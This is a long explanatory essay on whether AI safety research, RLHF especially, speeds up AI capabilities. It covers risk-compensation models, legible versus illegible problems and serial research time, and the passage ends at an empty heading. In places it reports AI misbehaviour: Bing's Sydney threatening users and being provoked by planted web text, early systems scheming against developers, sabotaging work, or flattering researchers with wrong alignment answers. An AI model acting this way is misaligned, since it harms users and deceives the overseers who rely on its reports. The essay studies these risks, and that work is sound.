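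Another test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, in its Bing search engine. Sydney insulted and threatened some users. The online post *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* collected examples, and in the comments the writer Gwern Branwen proposed that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. Microsoft described at length how it had made Sydney safe but did not mention reinforcement learning. Branwen later reported confirmation that Sydney was GPT-4 without RLHF.

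Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. If Branwen was right, Microsoft had started with a stronger model than ChatGPT's and ended up with a worse product. In March a Microsoft executive wrote that Bing's new chat modes involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", which fits the prediction. Christiano replied that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, a fault he did not see in text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages during a conversation, and users planted text online to provoke it.

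To reconcile the evidence, another participant suggested that RLHF may improve a model's typical answer only slightly while preventing many more of its worst ones. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about the worst answers, so a method that looks unimpressive in ordinary comparisons could still determine whether the product ships.

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he thought someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have "gotten pretty close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. Training once on human-written dialogues would not have been enough, in his view. People would have had to edit the model's own answers and train it on the edits over several rounds, which he said looks "a bit more like RL". If so, Christiano was roughly right about what supervised training could have achieved, and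 Habryka was right that it would have taken considerable work.

### Would others have built it anyway?

Habryka pointed out that by 2023 no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system. Anthropic had one, but its founders were former OpenAI staff. He also remembered Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that a lack of RLHF could not be holding back commercial use, because if it were, capability researchers would already have been working on RLHF. If ChatGPT showed that the lack of RLHF had been holding products back, then capability researchers had missed the opportunity and might have kept missing it for some time.

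Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do RLHF once it mattered commercially. Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted it, since Schulman wanted to make useful things.

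Schulman confirmed to Patel that GPT-3 prompted the change of direction. To train ChatGPT, his team mixed its conversations with data from the instruction-following project, which had grown out of the alignment team's research. Without that project, Schulman's team would probably still have built a chatbot, but it would first have had to collect the data and work out the method. Google already had its own chatbots, which Schulman remembered as more for fun than for practical help.

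One critic of Christiano's post argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims. "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", he wrote, and he thought this was the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He also argued that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the work's benefits.

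His reply applies to harms as well as benefits. If OpenAI's safety researchers had RLHF working two years before anyone else would have, then other researchers gained up to two years to study its weaknesses, and companies gained as much time with better products. The inevitability of RLHF limits both effects but doesn't eliminate them. Christiano argues that the early years helped safety more than commerce, because RLHF had little commercial value until language models became good enough to sell, and by then other people would have been ready to develop it. He also thought that holding it back would have led to a faster jump later.

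Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models much smaller than the largest GPT-3, but he acknowledged that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the research that RLHF was supposed to make possible had to wait for stronger models. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. Christiano found this the most convincing argument that his work had achieved little.

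### Safety research in general

Christiano, the critic who proposed subtracting X × acceleration in the January 2023 discussion of Altman's interview, also estimated there how much safety research as a whole speeds up AI. He expected that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. By his estimate, adding 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they are not trying to speed up progress.

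Over ten years, a 1% speed-up brings AI forward by about five weeks, and a 3% speed-up by three and a half months. Christiano called this a rough argument from general principles, which the details of a particular case could overturn. RLHF is the obvious case that might do so, because he attributed one to four weeks of speed-up to ChatGPT alone. At 1% a year, safety research would take two to eight years to produce that much.

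Christiano avoided the contradiction by blaming the release of ChatGPT rather than the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research without attracting public attention. OpenAI chose to release its assistant to the public, and he thought people concerned about safety should object to decisions like that rather than to research that makes products more usable. The distinction is reasonable, but a company that pays for such research usually intends to sell the result.

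Another participant objected that the average could be misleading because safety researchers had produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, such as RLHF. Christiano answered that capability researchers had plenty of clever ideas too, and that their real mistake had been spending too little on making models larger. If people concerned about safety had sped up AI, he thought they had done so mainly by helping OpenAI train GPT-3. His 1% excludes that work because it was a deliberate advance in capabilities.

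### Reinforcement learning since 2023

Developers now rely on reinforcement learning far more than they did when Christiano and Habryka were arguing. By May 2024, GPT-4's Elo rating had risen by about 100 points since its release, so the newer version would be expected to win 64% of head-to-head comparisons with the original. Schulman told Patel that most of the gain came from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including RLHF. Post-training still used a small share of the computing power, but he expected that share to grow.

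Much of the growth since then has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the solution to a maths problem or runs the model's code. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, an introduction to post-training, developers now combine this method with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format of questions and answers, and remains a necessary foundation. RLHF makes whole responses richer and more flexible. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves performance on questions with checkable answers and can lead to more complex behaviour as an agent.

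Habryka's belief that reinforcement learning could do things imitation could not looks more plausible than it did in 2023. But Christiano also said that RLHF would become more important with time. Its universal adoption does not show how long other companies would have taken to develop it. The method behind recent gains in maths and coding also does not need human preferences. It is closer to the older practice of rewarding a program for winning a game, which researchers could have applied to language models without RLHF.

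RLHF may still have brought those gains forward, because it gave companies several years of practice in running reinforcement learning on large language models. Neither Christiano nor Habryka included that practice in his estimate. If it saved even three months on the way to models that can do useful research, it would have mattered more than the one to four weeks Christiano estimated, and about as much as the speedup Habryka originally estimated.

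## How solving a safety problem can bring deployment forward

RLHF may have sped up AI by helping to make a product that people wanted. Safety research can also bring powerful AI closer without improving any model. If a developer is holding a system back because of a safety problem, solving the problem removes that reason to wait.

*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and adjusting what a model represents internally, acknowledges this possibility in an assessment of its own side effects. The method leaves the underlying model fixed, so it does not broadly improve general capabilities. But it might make people less worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and companies or countries might then race harder. Testing the model's abilities before and after applying the method would not detect this effect, because the change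 is in how the people in charge judge the risk.

### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, turned this worry into a general argument about which problems researchers should choose. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and government officials understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until the problem appears solved. It is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well go ahead regardless. Legibility is a matter of degree, but Dai treats it as all or nothing to keep the argument simple:

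1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while an illegible problem remains unsolved.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings forward the date at which they deploy very powerful AI.
4. An earlier date leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, some of which could cause an existential catastrophe.
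5. So work on highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it, much as capability research does.

The legible problems Dai gives as examples already affect releases. Most AI companies won't release a model that helps terrorists make biological weapons or says it wants to exterminate humanity. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because a reader who doesn't already see the problem will probably dismiss the example.

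If the argument is right, explaining an illegible problem to the people in charge is almost as good as solving it, since they would then wait for a solution. It may even be a better use of time, because companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. A project can also go from helpful to harmful partway through, if the problem it addresses becomes legible while other dangerous problems stay illegible. Dai criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, on similar grounds. The institute concentrates on the danger that misaligned AI will take over, so if somebody solved that problem, the public would lose the only reason it had heard for not building superintelligence.

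Legibility also depends on the audience. A problem that safety researchers discuss every day may be unknown to a minister or the head of a company. One commenter on Dai's post thought many researchers who experiment on current models already accept the argument's logic, and choose problems that companies are neglecting but will have to face before they deploy transformative AI. On this reading, these researchers differ from Dai mainly in expecting the problems to become obvious as AI improves. If they are right, work done now will be ready when leaders start asking for it. Dai is more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems.

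### Which stage the hidden problems belong to

The argument is strongest if the danger lies in superintelligence. Nobody can experiment on such a system yet, so its particular dangers are hard to demonstrate to a chief executive. Several of the problems that concern Dai are philosophical, such as the unsettled question of what is morally right, and they matter most once an AI is powerful enough to act on a wrong answer everywhere. Leaders who have seen researchers fix deception in weaker systems might think it is safe to continue.

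If the danger lies in early transformative AI, researchers are more likely to be able to demonstrate the dangerous problems, such as a model that sabotages the work it has been given. Solving one of these problems removes part of the danger. If leaders would have waited for the solution before deploying, finding it sooner mainly brings the benefits of AI sooner, so the work does little to prevent a catastrophe but doesn't cause one either. If they would have deployed anyway, the solution may prevent a catastrophe, and it doesn't speed up deployment by removing a reason to wait.

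Some readers of the post thought the philosophical problems could wait. One argued that these problems matter only at extremely high capability levels, so humans should hand them over to an aligned superintelligence. Another asked why they could not wait until developers had built a general AI that accepts correction, but acknowledged that somebody would have to decide when and how to correct it, and that public pressure could replace a right answer with a wrong one. Postponing the problems also assumes that the early systems are trustworthy enough to help, and making them trustworthy is largely work that counts as legible in Dai's argument.

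### Do leaders wait?

Several readers rejected the first premise. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to make leaders deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. However, the record so far may not be a good guide. Someone else in the discussion thought that current releases weren't very dangerous, so there was little reason to stop them.

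An economic model gives the doubters some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the computing power each may use for capability research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Rivalry accounts for most of that difference in risk. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety, instead of 5%, would lower the risk from racing only to 53.6%.

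The 75% is an illustrative assumption, and Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. We therefore can't learn from the model whether real companies race for this reason. If they do, unsolved safety problems have little influence on when they deploy, and solving one brings deployment forward only slightly.

Dai replied to the doubters that anyone who thinks leaders ignore most legible problems can apply the argument only to the problems that would hold up deployment. This narrower claim makes the first premise true by definition, but it also exempts much safety research from the argument.

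Dai's argument was prompted by unease at the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A critic responded that Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If Carlsmith stayed away, the critic said, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec and a greater risk of takeover. If that is right, Carlsmith's work is legible to everyone at the company but doesn't bring deployment forward.

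### Legible problems as a route to obscure ones

Another objection is that, even if leaders do wait, researchers may be unable to reach the obscure problems without working on the legible ones first. Dai reads Christiano's defence of RLHF this way, with instruction-following as the legible problem and supervising systems whose work people can't judge as the less legible one. Dai questions how promising the existing approaches to supervision are, and asks whether Christiano could have worked on still less legible problems, where success would be safer and more valuable.

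Becoming legible can also make a problem easier to solve. The critic who defended Carlsmith's move thought the best time to work on a risk is probably just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can reproduce the failure in a model and test remedies. Dai had compared legible and illegible problems assuming they were equally tractable, which they often aren't. The critic admitted that legible problems also attract more researchers, so each additional person contributes less.

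Research on a legible problem does not always reassure people either. Another reader gave the example of protecting models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. If the attempts keep succeeding, the research strengthens the case for caution. Premise 3 applies only when researchers solve the problem or appear to.

### Does the argument condemn every improvement?

One reader was suspicious of any argument that we shouldn't make something better because other people will respond badly. The usual answer to such arguments is that "good things are good" and that people should deal with the bad response directly. Dai replied that capability researchers could use the same defence. They could say that everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and capable, and that a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reader still saw a difference,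 because capability research directly builds the dangerous thing.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) set out conditions under which a safety improvement would do harm. Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her is wrong because she would fall from a greater height. They apply the same reasoning to AI on three assumptions: a serious safety failure will happen at some point; the more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome; and safety measures raise the AI's expected power at the first failure.

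Most safety measures don't meet these conditions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and consider three ways out. Safety might improve fast enough to prevent the failure, other measures might limit the damage, or the benefits and lessons of continuing might outweigh a worse first failure. They doubt that safety can keep pace, because it always depends on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage doesn't require precision.

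This argument depends mainly on the assumption that the climber will fall, in which case chalk can only change the height of the fall. It therefore leaves out the chance that a safety measure prevents the fall. Judging a real safety measure requires comparing how much it reduces the danger with how much extra risk people take in response.

### Risk compensation with one developer

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. Suppose safety research cuts the danger per unit of AI capability by 40%. A developer that deploys as much capability as before now runs 60% of the old risk. Since 1 / 0.6 is about 1.67, total risk rises only if the developer responds by deploying more than about 1.67 times as much capability.

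Phil Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, works out when a developer would go that far. Let S be the amount of safety work that other people have done, and C the capability the developer chooses to deploy, measured so that each extra unit is worth the same to the developer. Then

chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. It chooses C to make e^(−C/S) × (C + k) as large as possible. A little more capability raises the value of survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

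C = S − k

or zero if S is smaller than k. The chance of survival is then e^(−(1 − k/S)), and if k is positive, this falls as S rises. In other words, safety research makes catastrophe more likely. If k is zero, compensation cancels the research exactly, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does.

In this version, the developer can always gain from more capability. In reality, there is a limit beyond which more capability would not benefit the developer, even if it were perfectly safe. The table shows what happens without a limit and with a limit of 3 units when k is 1.

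| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% | 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% | 3 | 55% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Going from 3 units of safety work to 5 cuts the danger per unit of capability by 40%. Without a limit, the developer doubles its capability, which is more than the 67% increase that would cancel the improvement, so survival becomes less likely. This choice is rational by the developer's own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1.54 to 2.25. With the limit, capability can rise by only 50%, so survival becomes more likely.

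Trammell sees the same pattern in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety improvements made each flight much less dangerous, since airlines had little to gain by flying more recklessly.

So safety research is most likely to increase total risk when developers prefer no AI to a catastrophe and are deploying far less than they would if safety were no concern. A commenter doubted that the second condition holds today, arguing that AI companies show little "meaningful restraint", and thought it might never hold. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024 but expected this to change if developers could build systems that might bring utopia but carried a large risk of disaster. His model therefore gives less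 reason to worry about research that makes today's products safer than about research that makes a superintelligence seem safe enough to try.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though the evidence is stronger in NASCAR racing, where a little extra speed can win a race. Trammell thinks studies may miss some of the response because drivers take years to notice that their cars are safer. He expects people to offset only part of a safety improvement in most cases. The delay is also useful, because risk is lower until people adjust.

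### Competition and the performance limit

Robert Trager and colleagues added competition between companies in a 2022 working paper, which sets out the safety–performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, which turned the model into an interactive tool, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet the systems that companies deploy a few years later are as risky as before. In the model, a company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system and is more likely to beat its rivals. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, so each company can aim for higher performance, and competition can push companies to do so until their systems are as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

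As in Trammell's version, this effect stops when companies reach a level of performance that would be prohibitively expensive to exceed. Small safety advances may achieve nothing until companies reach that limit, but every advance after that reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation concludes, oddly, that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because careless companies are already at the limit. Small improvements are more likely to backfire among companies that are somewhat careful. The model leaves out capability spillover, which would mean that a safety advance also raises the limit.

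Total risk can rise above its original level only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and the rule that decides who wins the race takes a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. Trammell's formula rests on a similar assumption about the improvement, that extra safety work reduces the danger per unit by the same proportion however capable the system is.

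Many real safety methods probably don't work at every level of capability. One that reliably controls early transformative AI might fail on a superintelligence. A developer that knew this would use the method on the weaker system and have no new reason to build the stronger one. If the developer believed the method would keep working, it might build the stronger system too, and the method would then have made that system more dangerous by making it look safer. Trammell recommends work that makes medium-capability systems safer without making it much safer to deploy the high-capability systems that developers are holding back. He also favours safety work whose benefits developers underestimate, and evaluations that correct their estimates of the risk.

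### Who pays for safety

Trammell's developer chooses only how much capability to deploy. Real developers also decide how much to give up for safety, and becoming more capable can change that decision. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* starts from a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns but has to hurry, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. Its safety budget is the amount of usefulness it will give up to make its AI safer. If each further increase in its rate of progress is worth less than the one before, a more capable developer loses less by giving up some speed, so its safety budget grows.

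On this account, when capability spillover reaches a careful developer, the benefit offsets part of the harm. Redwood Research adds that this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to other companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. A careful developer gains no lead if its competitors make the same advance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In its model of competing firms, more resources per firm always bring general AI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on the size of the market. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

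The spending model also fails if the developer acts mainly to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer will then choose measures that those people can see and approve of, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most per dollar. Most of the money would go to problems they can easily understand, even if other problems were more dangerous.

Some advocates of regulation argue that voluntary safety research can even put a reckless company in the lead. When researchers show that an additional safeguard is necessary, cautious companies adopt it and slow down, while reckless companies ignore it. The reckless companies' models improve faster, which attracts investment and helps them build the next models, until the cautious companies are too far behind to catch up. With weaker safeguards, the cautious companies might have stayed close enough to win. The advocates conclude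 that safety research needs laws that make every company adopt its results.

This argument depends on the safety tax, the extra time and money needed to build an AI system safely. A safeguard that delays releases by months could produce this outcome, but one that adds almost no delay or expense would not. If a safeguard also improves the product, as RLHF did, even a reckless company has a reason to adopt it. The safety methods that spread most evenly across companies may therefore be the ones that also advance capabilities the most.

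Paying cautious companies to cover the tax may not avoid this. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models such subsidies and finds that they don't reliably improve safety unless the recipients are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

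## The case that superintelligence makes the speed-up too costly

People who think capability spillover does more harm than the research justifies usually believe that research on present models will help little with superintelligence, and that the research that would help needs many years no matter how many people work on it. If both beliefs are right, a typical empirical project does little to make superintelligence safe and leaves less time for the research that would.

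### How the early systems could fail

The safety researcher John Wentworth argues for the first belief in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless somebody first solves hard technical problems, and he thinks nobody yet knows how. Early transformative AI is much weaker, and Wentworth considers 2–20% a reasonable estimate of the chance that it successfully plots against people, but he thinks most of the danger comes later.

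Many safety researchers hope to use the early systems to solve the problems of superintelligence. In Wentworth's view, catastrophe is most likely to happen because this plan fails and nobody notices:

1. A company builds early transformative AI, and its safety team asks the system how to align a superintelligence.
2. The system produces "slop", an answer that looks fine at first glance but is wrong.
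3. The team accepts the answer. It can't test the answer without building a superintelligence, and all its experience is with weaker models.
4. The company builds the superintelligence in the belief that it is safe.

The early system doesn't need bad intentions for this to happen. It might flatter the team by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. If the researchers ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may give arguments that sound convincing, because convincing them is easier than solving the problem. Company leaders might also never ask for a solution, or might use a simplified version that doesn't work. Proof that the system is not scheming would not rule out any of these failures. Adding intermediate stages does not help either, since each generation of AI would have to get the next one to do the research properly.

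On this account, research that only stops early systems from turning on their developers removes a fairly small part of the danger. It might increase the rest by persuading people that they can handle more powerful systems, as solving a legible problem can. Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of the research Wentworth was criticising, replied that the early danger is large enough to deserve a substantial share of safety work.

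Wentworth's argument still leaves a case for some work on early systems. The failure he describes happens while people are relying on such a system, so it would be very valuable to learn how to get correct answers from it on questions that people can't easily check. But one reader of the essay objected that developers would use any technique for getting good research out of AI to build superintelligence sooner. If so, the empirical work that would help most to prevent the failure Wentworth describes also has some of the largest spillover.

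### Whether results carry over to superintelligence

Research on current models could still help if its lessons applied to much stronger ones. Wentworth doubts that they will still apply after even fairly small changes in how AI works. Before answering, today's reasoning models write out text that a person can read. If developers reached much stronger AI by lengthening that text by several factors of ten, it would resemble the records of a whole society. Nobody could read it all, and spot checks would reveal little because each passage would depend on its context. Some passages would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole behaved well. The text would also be a poor guide to the results, just as a charity can discuss poverty at length without reducing it.

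Christiano was more optimistic in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a 2018 podcast interview. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that researchers could make very capable systems safe even if developers built them with existing techniques. He argued that future AI would probably still involve training large neural networks, so anyone who couldn't make that safe would struggle whatever else changed. He also argued that if existing techniques went further than most people expected, there would be little time to start again.

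The leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks, which supports Christiano's reason for studying them but doesn't show that the resulting safety methods will keep working. As he described its position, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried that a system might behave well throughout training while pursuing some other aim that would show only in new circumstances. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having children, yet people want many other things, and in modern conditions those wants often lead them to have fewer children. Christiano answered that evolution involved no attempt to prevent this, whereas developers can look for situations in which a system would misbehave and include them in its training. He also expected AI systems to take over most of this work as they improved, so that people would not have to keep up with a superintelligence by themselves.

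Christiano gave a 50–60% chance that his view would look clearly better than the institute's in hindsight, and a 10–20% chance of the reverse. The evidence since then is indirect. RLHF has carried over from GPT-3 to far stronger models, so a safety method can outlast the systems researchers developed it on. But RLHF relies on people recognising a good answer, and Christiano expected trouble when they no longer could. Its success so far is little evidence of how it would do in that situation, which is the one that concerns Wentworth.

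### Research that needs 25 years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early version of the argument about time in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). FAI means friendly AI, or AI that is good for humanity. Yudkowsky suspected that faster economic growth was bad for the world because it would help AI research more than safety research. He thought safety depended more on insights that build on one another, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't help much if the second insight has to wait for the first. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a summary of his argument, adds that unsafe AI would benefit more from raw computing power.

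Serial time is the calendar time that a line of research needs however many people work on it. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then led the same institute, illustrated its importance with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years divide into pieces that take five years each, and different people can work on all of them at once. A team of 180 could finish in five years. With 1,800 people, it would take ten years even if only a tenth of them did the job correctly, and only half the time.
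- The other 100 person-years form four pieces, each of which takes 25 years from start to finish.

The four long pieces can run side by side, so the whole programme takes at least 25 years. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. A project that brings AI forward by two years leaves 24, which is too few to finish the long pieces even if the project completes all 900 person-years of the other research.

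| Years until advanced AI | Serial work finished if no time is lost? | If two years are lost? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 26 | Yes | No |
| 20 | No | No |

Losing two years is fatal only in the middle row, which is the case Soares chose. Nobody knows how long the serial work would take or when advanced AI will arrive, so a more realistic version would replace the sudden cut-off with a probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 20 years before the serial work is finished to 20 years after. The chance of finishing in time is then 50%, and each lost year reduces it by 2.5 percentage points. The one to four weeks that Christiano attributed to ChatGPT would reduce it by about 0.05 to 0.2 points. That loss is small, but a project that contributed nothing to the serial work would have no gain to offset it.

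Even in 2022, Soares did not expect AI to take decades. But he thought that if humanity's future goes well, it will probably be because there was more time than he expected. This makes it somewhat reasonable to plan for the middle row, since extra caution about timelines can't make a programme that needs 25 years succeed in five.

### Why a favourable ratio is not enough

Researchers sometimes defend a project by arguing that it advances safety more than capabilities. Soares thought that most such projects did more harm than good. In his model, a project that produces two units of safety progress for one of capability usually draws those two units from the 900 person-years of work that more people could supply later. Its capability progress reduces the calendar time left for the other 100 person-years, which must be done serially. The expression safety progress − X × acceleration misses this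 difference because it treats all safety progress as interchangeable, whereas no amount of parallel work can make up for a lost year when serial time is the constraint.

A project can still be worthwhile if it shortens the serial work by more than it shortens the time available. In the 26-year case, a project that brought AI forward by two years would be worthwhile if it also cut the long pieces from 25 years to 22. But it would have to shorten all four, because the work as a whole would still take 25 years if any one of them did.

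Soares was therefore more favourable to agent foundations, even if it might advance capabilities. This theoretical research tries to work out what goals, decisions and optimisation are in an intelligent system. He thought it contributed more to the serial part, and that its researchers were less likely to publish record-breaking AI results. But he also warned that if unusual research shortens timelines at all, it may shorten them a lot, because nobody else is likely to have the same idea a few months later. He wanted both theorists and mainstream researchers to be careful about what they published.

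Soares's clearest example of parallel work is a very large number of people studying an artificial mind until they understand what it is thinking. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He thought much of the alignment research of 2022 fell in between, and was generally more parallel the closer it came to observing how existing systems behave. He doubted that assigning more physicists to general relativity would have produced the theory sooner. In some fields, he argued, a generation has to grow up with a flawed framework before its members know enough, and are young enough, to replace it. If safety research needs three such rounds, five years is too short.

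Soares used the same point against capability researchers who plan to stop just short of dangerous AI and then study it. They expect many talented people to join them once the danger is obvious. Soares expected that stage to last only a few years, because other groups would make the same discoveries, secrets would leak, and enthusiasts would persuade themselves that it was safe to continue. Even a great many researchers could not do 25 years of sequential work in that time.

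### Is safety research more serial than capability research?

When he debated Yudkowsky in 2013, Christiano saw no good reason to think that adding researchers would make AI less safe. He compared AI with a dam whose safety depends on the builders understanding it before they build it, and argued that it would be strange to claim that more people working on the dam make them less likely to understand it in time. He also objected that Yudkowsky was treating one picture of how AI would develop as the only one, when in some others more parallel work would help safety. Yudkowsky put the odds at between two and four to one that safety has insight-heavy problems that are harder to divide among many researchers than the many improvised ways of building unsafe AI. Neither had data on how quickly comparable fields had advanced with different numbers of researchers.

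A critic of Soares's model noted that his examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial. Engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. The institute's defenders answered that safety research was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what a solution would involve even in principle. They said thousands of engineers could help apply the right framework once somebody had found it. The disagreement is therefore partly about Wentworth's question. If improved versions of present methods can make superintelligence safe, engineering is the better comparison, and losing a month does less harm.

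The critic also noted that researchers may not know which serial problems matter until they have done some of the parallel work. Experiments might reveal that one of the 25-year pieces is unnecessary, or that researchers have been using the wrong concepts. Soares's model leaves out this possibility because it fixes all the pieces at the start.

Capability research has serial steps too. If a safety project advances only the parts of capability research that many people could do at once, it may not make advanced AI arrive any sooner. One of Soares's readers raised this possibility, but suspected Soares thought building unsafe AI required few new insights. Progress since 2022 has come largely from scaling up and refining known methods, which is consistent with that view.

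Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that capability research nevertheless can't become arbitrarily fast, because some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only with technological advances such as faster chips. This limit might leave safety researchers more time between automated AI research and superintelligence than many forecasts allow. But it doesn't show whether safety or capability research depends more on steps that have to be done in sequence.

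### Could AI researchers do the slow work faster?

Soares's 25 years refers to research done by people. AI systems that can do research might get through the same sequence of ideas much more quickly, in which case a month lost now would matter less. Trammell points out that, unlike people, new copies of a model can start with everything existing copies have learned, and can share code and results without years of training. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, after which coordination may become the limit again.

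Copies of a model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that one Einstein and one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would. This matters especially for Soares's argument, which depends on newcomers seeing what their teachers missed. A million copies of one model might work through a framework quickly without noticing that it was the wrong one. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but today's AI teams are much less varied.

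Trammell thinks the effect of these limits has barely been studied. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The result might not apply to safety theory, because most of its problems have no such score to measure progress by.

The post that opened *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a late 2026 debate, opposed deliberately making models better at skills that safety research needs, such as philosophical reasoning. The same skills may speed up AI research in general, leaving less time for work that better AI can't hurry. Both sides accepted that AI labour could make up for some of the lost time, but people trying to get a bill through Congress, for instance, would gain little from having AI models six months ahead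 of today's. Raising money for a new research programme and developing ways to verify limits on computing power also take time.

One critic replied that better models increase the total amount of safety research done before it is too late. Another found Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 much more helpful than Opus 4.1 for empirical alignment work, which is evidence about the parallel part of Soares's model. The same critic explained why the serial part may be harder. In maths or AI research, a computer can often check an answer, so developers can have a model try a problem a vast number of times and reward the rare clever solution. In philosophy, developers have no reliable way to identify that solution, so training may reward a confused answer. The critic was still confident that developers could improve philosophical reasoning by other means, such as better training data, with little effect on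 general AI research.

If AI gets better at checkable work first, it may speed up capability research before it helps with safety theory, where slop may be hardest to detect. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is broadly hopeful about using AI for safety research, calls lack of time an "extremely serious" obstacle. Even with a system safe and capable enough to help, people might lack the time for the research or might not put enough money and computing power into it.

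### Dangerous power from obedient AI

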